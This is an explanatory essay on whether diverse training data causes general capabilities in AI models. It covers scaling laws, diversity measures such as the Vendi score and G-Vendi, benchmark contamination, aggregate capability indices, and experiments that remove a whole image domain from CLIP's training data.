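# Does the diversity of training data predict how general a model's capabilities become?

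## The question and why it is hard to test

In most fields, the best AI systems are general. The language models that lead in mathematics and programming also know a lot about Roman history, cooking and medical diagnosis, as Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) point out in *On the creation of narrow AI*. Developers who want a model for one field usually train a general model further on that field and rarely build one from scratch.

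General models also learn from unusually varied data. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the common explanation that these systems can do many different things because their training datasets are large and diverse. It is not obvious which of these two properties makes the models general. Varied data may cause general ability or merely tend to come with it.

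The answer matters for safety because, if broad data makes a model general, developers or governments might keep a model narrow by limiting its training data. Michaud and colleagues give reasons to want narrow models. They may have fewer dangerous capabilities, such as knowledge useful for chemical or biological weapons, and their workings may be easier to understand and verify.

Data diversity is how much the training examples vary, and the term is useful only if we specify what varies, such as the subjects, the kinds of task, or the settings in which a model acts. Generality is the range of tasks a model does well, including tasks unlike those in its training.

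Recent benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, mostly support the opening observation. On *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), which tests reasoning about experimental evidence, 24 general-purpose models averaged 37.3%, while four science-specialised models averaged 25.0%. General-purpose models also set the highest baseline on the astronomy questions in *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models* (2026). Materials research is an exception. In *FrontierMat* (2026), extra training on the field raised a fairly small model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, from 36.7% to 55.4%, about level with the 53.7% scored by OpenAI's much more general GPT-6 Astra. But the small model was already a general model before this training, so the result does not show that narrow data alone would have been enough.

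### How developers train a model

A language model is a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. It takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers run enormous amounts of text through the network and adjust the weights to improve its predictions. The result is a base model, which continues text well but does not reliably do what a user asks.

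Post-training makes the base model more useful. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on a smaller set of examples of good answers. This is usually called instruction tuning when the examples pair instructions with responses. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers or actions, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward may come from human judgements or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the result. Training can be diverse at every stage, through varied subjects in pretraining, varied instructions in fine-tuning, and varied environments (settings with their own rules, actions and feedback) in reinforcement learning.

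A domain is a group of training examples of one kind, such as code or legal text, and the data mixture is the share of the training data that comes from each domain. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) reports the mixture for Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. General web pages supplied 45% of it, books 30%, a second web collection 10%, news 10%, code from GitHub 4% and Wikipedia 1%. The researchers chose these shares, which don't match the sizes of the collections. GitHub was the largest on disk, yet it contributed less than a tenth as much to training as the general web pages did. The training distribution is the full range of examples and how often each kind occurs, so it depends on both the mixture and the contents of each domain.

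### Loss and the basic scaling law

Loss is a model's average prediction error. For each token, the error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a lot. Loss falls in a regular way as models and datasets grow, and researchers describe the pattern with a scaling law. The most widely used form comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who fitted it to more than 400 training runs:

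L = L∞ + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β)

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. L∞ is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by finite data. A and B scale these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

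Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found an error in the original fit and re-estimated the values from the published plots as L∞ = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. For Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, this gives a loss of about 1.97. Of that, 1.817 is irreducible, 0.081 comes from the model's limited size and 0.075 from its limited data. The total loss corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% for the correct next token.

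*Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the formula works well in the middle of the range but is off by several percent when a model is very large or very small for its data, because size and data interact. Raising the sum of the two penalty terms to an additional exponent cut the average error by a factor of 1.5 to 3.

Neither version contains a term for diversity. D counts tokens, so a trillion tokens of recipes count the same as a trillion tokens from a whole library. The fitted constants depend on the training text, but they describe loss on the same kind of text. A model trained only on recipes could reach a very low loss, partly because recipes are predictable, and still be useless at everything else.

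That is why the choice of test matters. An in-distribution test uses new examples of the kinds found in the training data, while an out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses kinds of examples that were absent from it. *Facts in Stats* (2025) ran both tests on small models trained on artificial sequences, each of which placed a fact inside a template. The in-distribution test used only pairings of fact and template from training, while the OOD test put known facts into templates where they had never appeared. A model that had memorised whole sequences could pass only the in-distribution test. Showing generality, in the sense that matters here, therefore requires OOD tests.

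### Four ways diversity could act

The simplest way diverse training data can broaden a model's capabilities is by covering more kinds of cases, so that more of what users later ask resembles something in the data. The model may then look general even though each answer stays close to its training data, because requests that would be out-of-distribution for a narrower model are in-distribution for this one.

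Diversity could also work through transfer, where training on one kind of task improves performance on another. Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, cite repeated findings that code in the training data improves mathematical reasoning. Other combinations worsen performance, which researchers call interference.

A third possibility is that diverse training pushes a model towards a general method. A network can learn a separate solution for each of a handful of tasks, but with enough tasks, one method that solves them all may be easier to learn, and that method may also work on tasks absent from training. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) gives a small-scale example. Each task was a linear function, represented by a direction in space, which the model had to work out from examples in its input.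 Models trained on a narrow range of directions did well only near that range. Once the range passed roughly 120 degrees out of a possible 180, they did well in every direction, including those absent from training.

Finally, broad data may supply prerequisite skills. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on an artificial puzzle in which a hard task combined four easy ones. When the training data included the easy tasks, 27 of 40 networks learned the hard one. None of the 40 networks trained only on the hard task learned it, although they trained on at least as many examples of it. Michaud and colleagues call the puzzle fairly contrived and note that many narrow models, such as those for self-driving cars, train perfectly well on their own domain without a broad corpus of text.

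An invented example shows how these four accounts differ. Suppose a developer trains a model on algebra, physics, computer code, chess and cookery. The developer then trains a second model, replacing the algebra with more material from the other four subjects, and tests both models on algebra and physics.

| If diversity acts through | Algebra score | Physics score | What would repair the damage |
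|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Falls sharply | Barely changes | Algebra problems, or others very like them |
| Transfer | Falls | Slips | For physics, enough extra physics |
| A general method | Largely holds up, if the other subjects are varied enough | Holds up | If too few subjects remain, almost any varied new ones |
| Prerequisite skills | Falls sharply | Collapses | Algebra, or another source of the same skill; extra physics does little |

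Real models probably combine several of these, so the results of an actual removal would match the table only roughly. The differences still matter to anyone who wants to restrict a model. If coverage dominates, removing a subject from the training data removes the matching ability and leaves the others intact. If the model has learned a general method, the ability survives the removal. If the subject is a prerequisite for other abilities, removing it also damages abilities that the developer wanted to keep. Michaud and colleagues raise a related question about the network's internals. If a model's apparent generality comes from a large collection of task-specific circuits, it should be possible to move the relevant ones into a strong specialist. If it comes from a single algorithm, it may be hard to build a narrow system as strong as a general one.

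### Why comparing existing models does not settle it

The obvious approach is to compare models trained on broad data with models trained on narrow data, but broad datasets usually differ from narrow ones in other ways too.

Diverse datasets are usually larger, and size alone affects the loss. In the Chinchilla example, the scaling law predicts that cutting the data to a tenth without changing the mixture would raise the loss by about 0.10, which is more than the entire data penalty before the cut. Someone comparing a specialist trained on the smaller dataset with a generalist trained on the larger one could easily mistake this effect of size for an effect of breadth.

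Data sources also differ in quality. A specialist collection may be carefully edited while a web crawl is full of spam, or the specialist collection may be messier. Besiroglu and colleagues mention earlier work in which the best number of tokens per parameter changed with data quality, so how useful a token is for training varies even apart from any effect of diversity.

Similarity between the training data and the test is harder to spot. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 base models from before and after November 2023. At equal computing power, the newer models led by 7 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and by 19 on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. When the researchers gave every model the same additional training on each type of task, the lead shrank to half a point.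 The newer models had apparently already had more of that training, so it would be wrong to credit their lead to richer data in general.

Large corpora can also contain reworded versions of test questions. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched Olmo 3's public training data for items that differ in wording from a test question but teach its solution. They found such items for 76% of the problems in one programming benchmark, CodeForces, and for every problem in another, MBPP. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these items. When the team fine-tuned Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the questions in a reasoning benchmark, scores rose by about 20 points on both that half and the half it had not trained on. Scores on a related benchmark stayed flat, but they were near chance to begin with, so that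 result is less informative. A broad corpus is likely to hold more of these near-copies than a narrow one, so a model trained on it may score higher because it has seen similar questions rather than because its capabilities are more general.

Comparing the leading models with each other avoids some of these problems, but it is a weak test of breadth because they all learn from vast collections drawn from across the internet, and hardly any have narrow training data. Most developers also do not publish their pretraining data. Models with documented data help only in part. Hamidieh and colleagues studied 52 of them and warn that model size and quantity of data rise together, that the mixtures vary in only a few ways, and that the resulting estimates are associations, which do not by themselves establish causes. They then trained small models on chosen mixtures as a check.

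A controlled test therefore has to change the diversity of the data while holding fixed the model's size and design, the total number of tokens, the amount of training, the quality of the data and, as far as possible, its closeness to the test. Not everything can stay fixed at once, because adding a domain either leaves fewer examples of the others or increases the total. The length of training can also change the answer. In *Facts in Stats*, the most diverse data gave the best results only when training was long enough, and an intermediate level of diversity did better with a short budget. Since a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, researchers run nearly all such tests on small models, often with artificial data, and it is usually uncertain how far the results apply to large ones.

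Feng and Frank (2026), in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, come close to the ideal on a very small scale. They trained models of 17 million parameters on transcripts of speech recorded around young children. Every training set had 100,000 words from the same recording project, drawn from speech around 1, 3, 10 or 18 children. Models trained on speech from around more children were better at predicting new speech pooled from all the children. On the fitted trend, the improvement from 1 child to 18 was about 0.36 bits per word. Scores on a grammar test showed no clear trend. The similarity of word frequencies between training and test data explained more of the improvement in prediction than the number of children did, as one would expect if most of the benefit came from coverage.

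## Measuring diversity and generality

To test whether diverse data makes a model general, researchers have to measure both the data's diversity and the model's generality. Neither has a standard measure, and the choice of measure can change the result.

The easiest way to measure diversity is to count things such as speakers, websites or domains. In Feng and Frank's child-speech experiment, the number of children accounted for 67% of the variation in how well the models predicted new speech, while the similarity of word frequencies between the training and test data accounted for 93%. But a measure of diversity has to use the training data alone, so that similarity doesn't qualify, because calculating it also requires the test data.

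### Counting domains

In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) split diversity into three parts, following an older scheme that draws on ecology and economics. Variety is the number of categories, balance is how evenly the items spread across them, and disparity is how much the categories differ from one another.

A count of domains captures only variety. Entropy captures balance as well. If domain i supplies a share p_i of the data, the entropy is

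H = −Σ p_i log p_i

The entropy H of the domain shares is zero when all the data comes from one domain and highest when every domain supplies the same share. Its exponential, exp(H), is easier to interpret because it gives the effective number of domains, meaning the number of equally large domains that would have the same entropy. Chinchilla's mixture of six domains has an entropy of 1.36, or about 3.9 effective domains.

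Entropy ignores disparity, which is how different the domains are from one another. Two of the six domains were collections of web pages, and combining them under one label would cut the effective number of domains to 3.0, even though the text would be the same.

### Distances between texts

Researchers can use embeddings to measure a dataset's diversity without labels. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a text, and texts with similar meanings usually get similar lists. The most common embedding-based measure is the average distance between all pairs of texts in the dataset.

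The average distance between texts is a rather poor measure of diversity because it becomes less sensitive as diversity grows, as Friedman and Dieng (2022) show in *The Vendi Score*. Suppose a dataset consists of equally large groups, with near-identical texts inside each group and unrelated texts in different groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average distance is about 0.5 for two groups, 0.75 for four and 0.875 for eight.

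Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding-based measures on sets of 10,000 items, changing variety, balance or disparity one at a time. Average distance correlated well with the true order of the sets on artificial data, but only about half as well on sentences from Wikipedia, and Su and colleagues advise against using it. The best measure, graph entropy, reached an average correlation of 0.88, and the Vendi score, which the next part explains, reached 0.77. No measure responded to only one of the three parts of diversity, and the results for average distance varied a good deal with the embedding model. Since the researchers did not train any models on these sets, the test shows only how well each measure detects diversity, not whether the diversity helps a model.

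An earlier measure, the Task2Vec diversity coefficient, compares texts by their effect on a model. In *Beyond Scale*, Miranda, Lee and colleagues (2023) took random batches of text from a dataset. For each batch, they retrained the last layer of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and estimated how much each of its weights mattered for predicting that batch (the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix). The coefficient is the average distance between the batches' lists of estimates. Patents scored 0.158 and medical abstracts 0.168, while the Pile, a collection from many sources, scored 0.246.

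Miranda and colleagues also trained 44 models, with between 51 million and 7 billion parameters, to see whether the coefficient predicted performance. They trained some on patents, some on medical abstracts and some on an even mix, with the same number of tokens in each comparison. The mix had the highest coefficient, 0.195, and models trained on it had the lowest loss on two broad web collections. They conclude that diversity caused the improvement. But they compared only three training sets, and the mix may have done better because it covered more of the words and topics found on the web. A higher coefficient also can't always mean better training data, because random tokens score 0.404, far above any real text.

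### The Vendi score

The Vendi score extends the idea of an effective number to items without labels. Friedman and Dieng start with a similarity function that gives 1 for two identical items and 0 for two unrelated ones. For n items, the similarities form an n × n matrix K. Every diagonal entry is 1, since each item is identical to itself, so dividing the matrix by n makes the diagonal add up to 1.

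The score uses the eigenvalues of K/n. Multiplying a vector by a matrix usually changes its direction, but some vectors only become longer or shorter, and the eigenvalues are the factors by which they do so. The n eigenvalues always add up to the sum of the diagonal, which here is 1. They are also never negative, provided that the similarity function is positive semidefinite, a condition that the usual similarity measures for embeddings meet. Numbers that are never negative and add up to 1 can take the place of the shares in the entropy formula:

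Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ_i log λ_i)

Here λ_i is the i-th eigenvalue, and 0 log 0 counts as 0.

Eigenvalues are a good replacement for shares because the two are equal when the data consists of unrelated groups of identical items. A group of m items then appears in K/n as an m-by-m block with every entry equal to 1/n, and the block's only nonzero eigenvalue is m/n, the group's share of the data. The Vendi score therefore equals the effective number of groups, even if nobody has labelled them. When items are partly alike, the score falls between its values for identical items and for unrelated ones.

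Four items are enough to work this out by hand:

| Four items | Eigenvalues of K/4 | Entropy | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Two identical pairs, unrelated to each other | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | log 2 = 0.693 | 2 |
| All unrelated | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | log 4 = 1.386 | 4 |
| Two identical pairs, with a similarity of 0.8 between the pairs | 0.9, 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.325 | 1.38 |

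In the last case, every row of K/4 contains 0.25 twice and 0.2 twice. Multiplying by K/4 shrinks the vector (1, 1, 1, 1) to 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.9 of its length and the vector (1, 1, −1, −1) to 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.1 of its length, without changing the direction of either. The entropy is −0.9 log 0.9 − 0.1 log 0.1 = 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.325, and exp(0.325) is 1.38, so the four items count as little more than one because the two pairs are so alike.

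What the score measures depends on the similarity function. With embeddings of meaning, it measures variety of meaning, which may or may not be the kind of variety that helps a model. In *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025) built 53 sets of 10,000 instructions, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on each, and compared 11 existing diversity measures with the quality of the models' answers. The Vendi score had a correlation of 0.78 with quality. In a smaller repeat with Qwen 2.5 7B, this fell to 0.60, and the correlation for a measure called facility location fell from 0.77 to 0.08. Their own measure, NovelSum, gives more weight to differences between close neighbours and reached 0.97 with Llama and 0.90 with Qwen. However, it is sensitive to its settings, and the Llama correlation drops to 0.55 without that weighting. Some of the sets also consisted mostly of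 duplicates, which makes a high correlation easier to get.

*Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for training data with up to 65 problem-solving approaches per question. Using more approaches raised the Vendi score, and the best models tended to have high scores, but a higher score did not always bring a larger gain.

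### Why G-Vendi uses gradients

Jung, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Prismatic Synthesis*, looked for a kind of similarity that reflects what a model learns from an example. They chose the loss gradient. This is a list with one number for each weight in the model, which gives the rate at which the loss on the example would change if that weight changed. Training on an example z moves the weights a small step, of size η, in the direction opposite to its gradient. To a first approximation, the effect on another example z′ is

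reduction in loss on z′ ≈ η × (gradient for z · gradient for z′)

where the dot stands for the inner product. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on z improves the model's predictions for z′. If they are at right angles, it makes almost no difference, and if they point in opposite directions, it does harm. A problem about trains and a problem about cakes could have similar gradients if the same equation solves both, even though their embeddings are far apart.

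When the test's contents are unknown, a training set whose gradients point in many directions is more likely to include examples that help on it. This is a form of the coverage argument, applied to gradient directions instead of topics.

G-Vendi is the Vendi score of these gradients. Jung and colleagues calculate them with a small existing model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and scale them all to the same length. They then use a random projection to compress each gradient from roughly half a billion numbers to 1,024, which approximately preserves the similarities between gradients.

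### Testing diversity with size and quality held steady

Jung and colleagues fine-tuned more than 300 models to check whether G-Vendi predicts performance. One model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, wrote all the examples, which kept their quality about the same. It produced 1.5 million math problems with solutions and 1.5 million examples of language inference, the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

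The researchers drew 300 subsets from these pools, each containing 10,000, 50,000 or, for mathematics only, 100,000 examples. Because random subsets would all have been about equally diverse, they made some more varied by sampling evenly from clusters of similar examples, and others less varied by repeatedly adding examples close to those already in the set. They trained Llama-3.2-1B on the mathematics sets and the even smaller DeBERTa-v3-large on the inference sets.

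Jung and colleagues then tested each model on seven tests that differed from the data used to seed the pool. Because a three-point gain means more on a hard test than on an easy one, they divided each score by the score of a reference model trained on the full pool, then averaged the seven ratios. The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and performance at the largest scale. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the models by the measure gave the same order as ranking them by performance.

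| Measure of diversity | Mathematics, unseen tests | Language inference, unseen tests | Mathematics, in-distribution tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Vendi | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Entropy of the skills that problems require | 0.81 | – | 0.70 |
| Vendi score of embeddings | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Average distance between embeddings | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Entropy of word pairs | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
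| Average perplexity (how surprising a model finds the text) | −0.63 | 0.60 | −0.34 |

G-Vendi did best in every column, although the embedding measures were also useful. Diversity mattered most on the unseen tests, where varied sets of 10,000 examples often beat less varied sets of 100,000. This happened less often on the in-distribution tests, where the size of the set had more influence.

The comparison of 10,000 with 100,000 examples is easy to overinterpret. The researchers built the least varied sets from close neighbours, so those 100,000 examples held far less distinct material than one would expect from their number. Quantity also mattered, since even the best sets of 100,000 reached only about 80% of the reference model's performance on the unseen tests.

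In a second experiment, the researchers tested which kind of variety helps. They generated one collection, DiverseReason, from 10,000 seed problems and 100 personas, which are short descriptions of invented people that shape a problem's setting and wording. They generated the other, DiversePersona, from 100 seed problems and 10,000 personas, so its topics and phrasing were more varied than DiverseReason's but its reasoning was less varied.

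With 10,000 training examples, models reached 54.8% of the reference performance on DiverseReason and 38.2% on DiversePersona. With 50,000 examples, the figures were 63.5% and 42.1%. Models trained on 10,000 examples with varied reasoning therefore outperformed those trained on 50,000 with varied topics. The Vendi score of the embeddings was slightly higher for DiversePersona, so a developer relying on it would have picked the worse dataset, whereas G-Vendi was higher for DiverseReason. This is good evidence that, for mathematics at least, variety of reasoning matters more than variety of topic. However, the two collections differed a hundredfold in the number of original problems behind them, so DiverseReason's advantage may come partly from having more kinds of problem that resemble those in the tests.

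Jung and colleagues also used gradients to produce new data. Their method groups existing examples by gradient, generates new ones and keeps only those that fall into sparsely filled groups. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on a million of these mathematics problems averaged 75.3% on seven harder tests. A rival of the same size averaged 72.8%, although it had learned from the solutions of a model about 20 times larger than the one Jung and colleagues used. Because the two datasets came from different sources, this comparison cannot isolate the effect of diversity. In a closer comparison, when the researchers generated problems without checking for variety, performance levelled off at around 50,000 to 100,000 examples, and varying the personas did not prevent this.

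These experiments are weaker evidence about general ability than the correlation of 0.9 might suggest. The 300 runs used very small models. Larger models, up to 8 billion parameters, showed the same tendency, but the researchers tried them on only five of the mathematics sets. All the training was post-training, so every model had already learned from a broad collection of text. The unseen tests also stayed within the subject of the training data, so a model fine-tuned on mathematics problems was tested on other mathematics problems, such as school exam questions or word problems with irrelevant sentences, and never on law or biology. Jung and colleagues warn that G-Vendi cannot rank two arbitrary datasets, since the correlation appears only when quality is tightly controlled.

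### Measuring generality

Nobody can test a model on every possible task, so researchers usually average its scores on a set of held-out tests, like the seven that Jung and colleagues used. That average depends on which tests they include and how they score them. When Feng and Frank raised the training budget from 100,000 words to 250,000, training on speech around more children again improved prediction, but whether it improved grammar depended on the measure. Their main grammar score showed no statistically significant gain, but another way of scoring the same test did show one. A second grammar test showed no clear effect.

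Another approach measures how strongly scores on different tests correlate. Psychologists have known since 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) tests for the same pattern in language models. It finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation between models, known as the first principal component or common factor. This factor accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 language models on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming, compared with the 40–60% typical for people.

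In larger samples, the common factor explains less of the variation in models' benchmark scores, but still most of it. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on 10 benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70% and finds up to three factors that are distinguishable from chance.

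A table of correlations between tests is also a similarity matrix, so the Vendi formula can be applied to it. Krakauer's eigenvalues give a score of about 1.5, which means his five tests distinguish these models about as well as one and a half unrelated tests would.

In 2024 Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto had already used this regularity to predict how models will do on a complex task. Their observational scaling laws make these predictions from a few common factors in the benchmark scores of existing models, without training new ones.

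The best-known single measure is now the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from 41 benchmarks. A plain average would not work, because few models have taken all the tests and the older tests have become too easy. The index therefore borrows item response theory from educational testing, where it serves to compare students who sat different exams. The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out, estimates a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a slope a for each benchmark, so that

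expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability. Because models and benchmarks share one scale, scores on hard and easy benchmarks can be compared. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (2025) at 150.

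Epoch AI justifies using a single scale by how strongly benchmark results are correlated. Across 17 benchmarks, the median rank correlation was 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

Part of this agreement comes from progress over time. Models released years apart differ on almost any task, so including both old and new models raises the correlations, as Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* points out. Krakauer tried to reduce this effect by analysing shorter periods. On four tests, the common factor explained 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024. It explained only 64% from September 2024 onwards, when models trained to reason at length appeared, but that period included just four models, too few to establish a trend.

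### What a single score hides

A strong common factor does not show why models improve on many tests at once. Krakauer notes that it could come from a shared way of processing information or from overlapping training data. If each new model learns from a larger and broader collection of text, coverage alone could raise its scores in every subject, without transfer between subjects or a general method.

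The factor also describes differences between models, not the breadth of any one model. If every model failed completely at some task, that task would add nothing to the variation, and the common factor could still look very strong. Nearly all the models in these analyses are generalists, so the high correlations are little help in predicting how a model with narrow training data would score.

More simply, two models with the same average can differ in breadth. Suppose one model scores 60% on each of five subjects, while another scores 100% on three and 0% on two. Both average 60%, but only the first can do something useful in every subject. Real models differ less starkly, but in Krakauer's data, scores on a programming test and on a hard test of general knowledge were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.04. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a second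 pattern in scores on 39 benchmarks after removing the common factor, and named it after Anthropic's Claude models.

The choice of benchmarks also limits the index. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* interprets the strong common factor it found partly as a sign that many popular tests measure much the same thing. Training data that resembles the benchmarks can inflate the index too.

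The detail lost in the index may be what matters most to anyone who wants to restrict a model. Suppose a developer removed all virology from the training data, and the model completely lost its ability in virology. If only one of the 41 benchmarks covered the subject, the index would barely change. Evaluators would have to compare scores subject by subject to see whether the removal had worked and what else the model had lost.

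## Coverage: what image models show about unfamiliar domains

To find out whether broad data creates general ability or only leaves fewer cases unfamiliar, researchers can remove a whole domain from the training data and then test the model on it. Image models suit this test because a picture's style is fairly easy to separate from its subject. A photograph and a pencil sketch can both show a dog, so removing the sketches still leaves plenty of photographs of dogs. Most of this work uses CLIP, an image-text model from OpenAI. CLIP performed much better than earlier models on sketches, paintings and unusual photographs, and researchers have disagreed about why.

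### CLIP and effective robustness

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), Radford, Kim and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with its accompanying text. To cover as many subjects as possible, they searched for 500,000 words, phrases and names, and took up to 20,000 pairs for each.

CLIP uses one network to turn images into embeddings and another to do the same for texts. Each training step takes a batch of 32,768 image-text pairs and adjusts the weights to move each image's embedding closer to that of its own text and away from those of the other texts in the batch. To classify a picture, a user writes a description for each possible answer, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the description whose embedding is closest to the picture's. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it needs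 no labelled examples.

The usual test is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. CLIP matched the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled photographs that ResNet-50 trained on. Researchers have also built variants of the test, including ImageNet-V2, which has new photographs gathered in much the same way as the originals, ImageNet-Sketch, which has black-and-white sketches, and ImageNet-R, which has art and other renditions. Most models trained on ImageNet lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet-V2, while CLIP loses about 6.

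Raw scores on the unusual tests can mislead, because a model that does better on ordinary photographs usually does better on the variants too. Effective robustness corrects for this. Researchers take a set of models trained on ImageNet and fit a curve, β, that predicts accuracy on the unusual test from accuracy on the ordinary one. For a new model f,

effective robustness = accuracy of f on the unusual test − β(accuracy of f on the ordinary test)

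Effective robustness is the number of points by which a model beats, on unfamiliar kinds of images, ImageNet-trained models that do equally well on ordinary photographs. Training a model on a random subset of its data lowers its accuracy but not its effective robustness, so the amount of data cannot explain CLIP's advantage.

### Tracing the advantage to the data

In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested four differences besides size that might explain why CLIP was more robust than earlier models: the training distribution, the use of captions in training, the wording of the descriptions at test time, and the method of matching images with captions.

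To test the effect of captions, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of ImageNet's photographs. They trained one model on the photographs with these texts and another on the same photographs with the usual category labels. Neither was clearly more robust than an ordinary ImageNet model.

They then removed most of the language from about 15 million captioned Flickr photographs, a dataset that produces a robust CLIP model. They trained a network on the images alone and fine-tuned it with labels made by searching the captions for category names. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the unusual tests, while CLIP, trained on the same photographs with full captions, scored 37.9% and 19.9%. Changing the wording of the descriptions did not explain CLIP's advantage either, nor did applying similar matching methods to ImageNet, which left the training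 distribution as the remaining explanation.

Fang and colleagues attribute the advantage to a more diverse distribution, but they compared whole datasets and did not vary diversity alone. A web collection might help because its variety helps the network learn a better way to recognise objects, or because it already contains many sketches.

Radford and colleagues had already found a case that fits the second explanation. CLIP correctly read only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard test, which is worse than a very simple statistical model working on the raw pixels. They searched CLIP's training data and found almost no images like these digits. They concluded that CLIP does little about poor generalisation and depends on the assumption that "all data will be effectively in-distribution", which they call naive.

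### Removing near-copies, then a whole domain

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested whether near-copies of the test pictures in the training data explained the result. They took LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, removed duplicates to leave 200 million images, and added ImageNet's training photographs. For each test sketch, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and removed every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch, so that LAION was no closer to the test than ImageNet was.

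Removing the near-copies took 8.3 million images out of the training data, and accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. The retrained model scored 68.3% on ordinary photographs. An ImageNet-trained model with that score would get about 14% on the sketches, so the retrained model's effective robustness was about 31 points, compared with roughly 36 before the removal. The near-copies therefore accounted for only a small part of the advantage.

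The researchers pointed out a gap in their method. If the test included a sketch of a dog, they removed very similar sketches of dogs from the training data but left in sketches of other animals and objects. The model could still have learned from these how sketches work.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, call this problem domain contamination. It occurs when the training data contains images in the same style as the test pictures, even if it contains no copies of them. To measure it, they labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly by texture. Photographs keep fine texture, while sketches, paintings and graphics flatten or simplify it. They then trained classifiers on these labels and made them strict enough that about 98% of the images accepted for each group belonged there.

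By this strict standard, at least 7.9% of the 200 million LAION images were renditions, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet. After the removal of near-copies, at least 6.4% of the dataset from the 2023 study, or more than 11 million images, were still renditions.

The researchers then built LAION-Natural, which contains 57 million natural images and almost no renditions. They trained CLIP on it and on two other datasets of the same size. They then removed test pictures that were in the wrong group and tested all three models on photographs and renditions.

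| Training set (57 million images) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

The model trained without renditions lost more than half its accuracy on renditions and did slightly better on photographs. This is what we would expect if diversity acts mainly through coverage. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million and 57 million images, so adding more photographs did not reduce it.

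The last row of the table shows that adding only renditions restored the accuracy, so the absence of ambiguous images, which the filter had also discarded, does not explain the loss. The researchers did not control which objects appeared in each set, but the good results on photographs suggest that missing objects were not the main problem.

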